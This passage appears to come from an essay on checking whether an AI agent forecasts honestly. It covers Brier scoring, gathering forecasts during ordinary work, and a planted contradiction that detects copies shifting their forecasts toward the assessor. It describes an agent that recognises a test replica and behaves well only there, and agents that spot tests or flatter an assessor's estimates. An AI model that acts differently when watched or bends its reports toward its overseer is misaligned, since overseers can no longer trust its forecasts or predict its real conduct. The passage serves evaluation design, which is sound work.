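Scoring forecasts against what happens would discourage both habits. If the agent's original forecast gave the true probabilities, giving the expected forecast instead would worsen its Brier score by about 0.34 on average. This works for events that the agent doesn't control, such as customer traffic, but not for its own actions on a replica that it recognises, because it can forecast that the backups will survive and then leave them alone. Its forecast would be accurate and agree with the engineer's, and she would have predicted its behaviour correctly, but she would still know nothing about what it will do on the real server.

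The engineer could instead collect forecasts during ordinary work. If the company requires the agent to record the expected downtime before every restart, the forecast is part of the job and nothing about it suggests a test. She could write down her own estimates for the same restarts and compare them with the agent's later. If the two usually differ widely in daily work but nearly match on the replica, she should trust the comparison from daily work.

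Another check is to let the agent see that the assessor is wrong about something. Suppose she writes in her instructions that a restart takes two seconds, while the server's logs show that it takes two minutes. She tells some copies of the agent that she will compare their forecasts with hers and tells the others nothing. If the first group's forecasts are closer to two seconds than the second group's, those copies are shifting their forecasts toward her opinion. The check takes little effort and puts no data at risk. But an agent that is good at spotting tests may spot this one, because this kind of contradiction between instructions and logs makes models suspicious.
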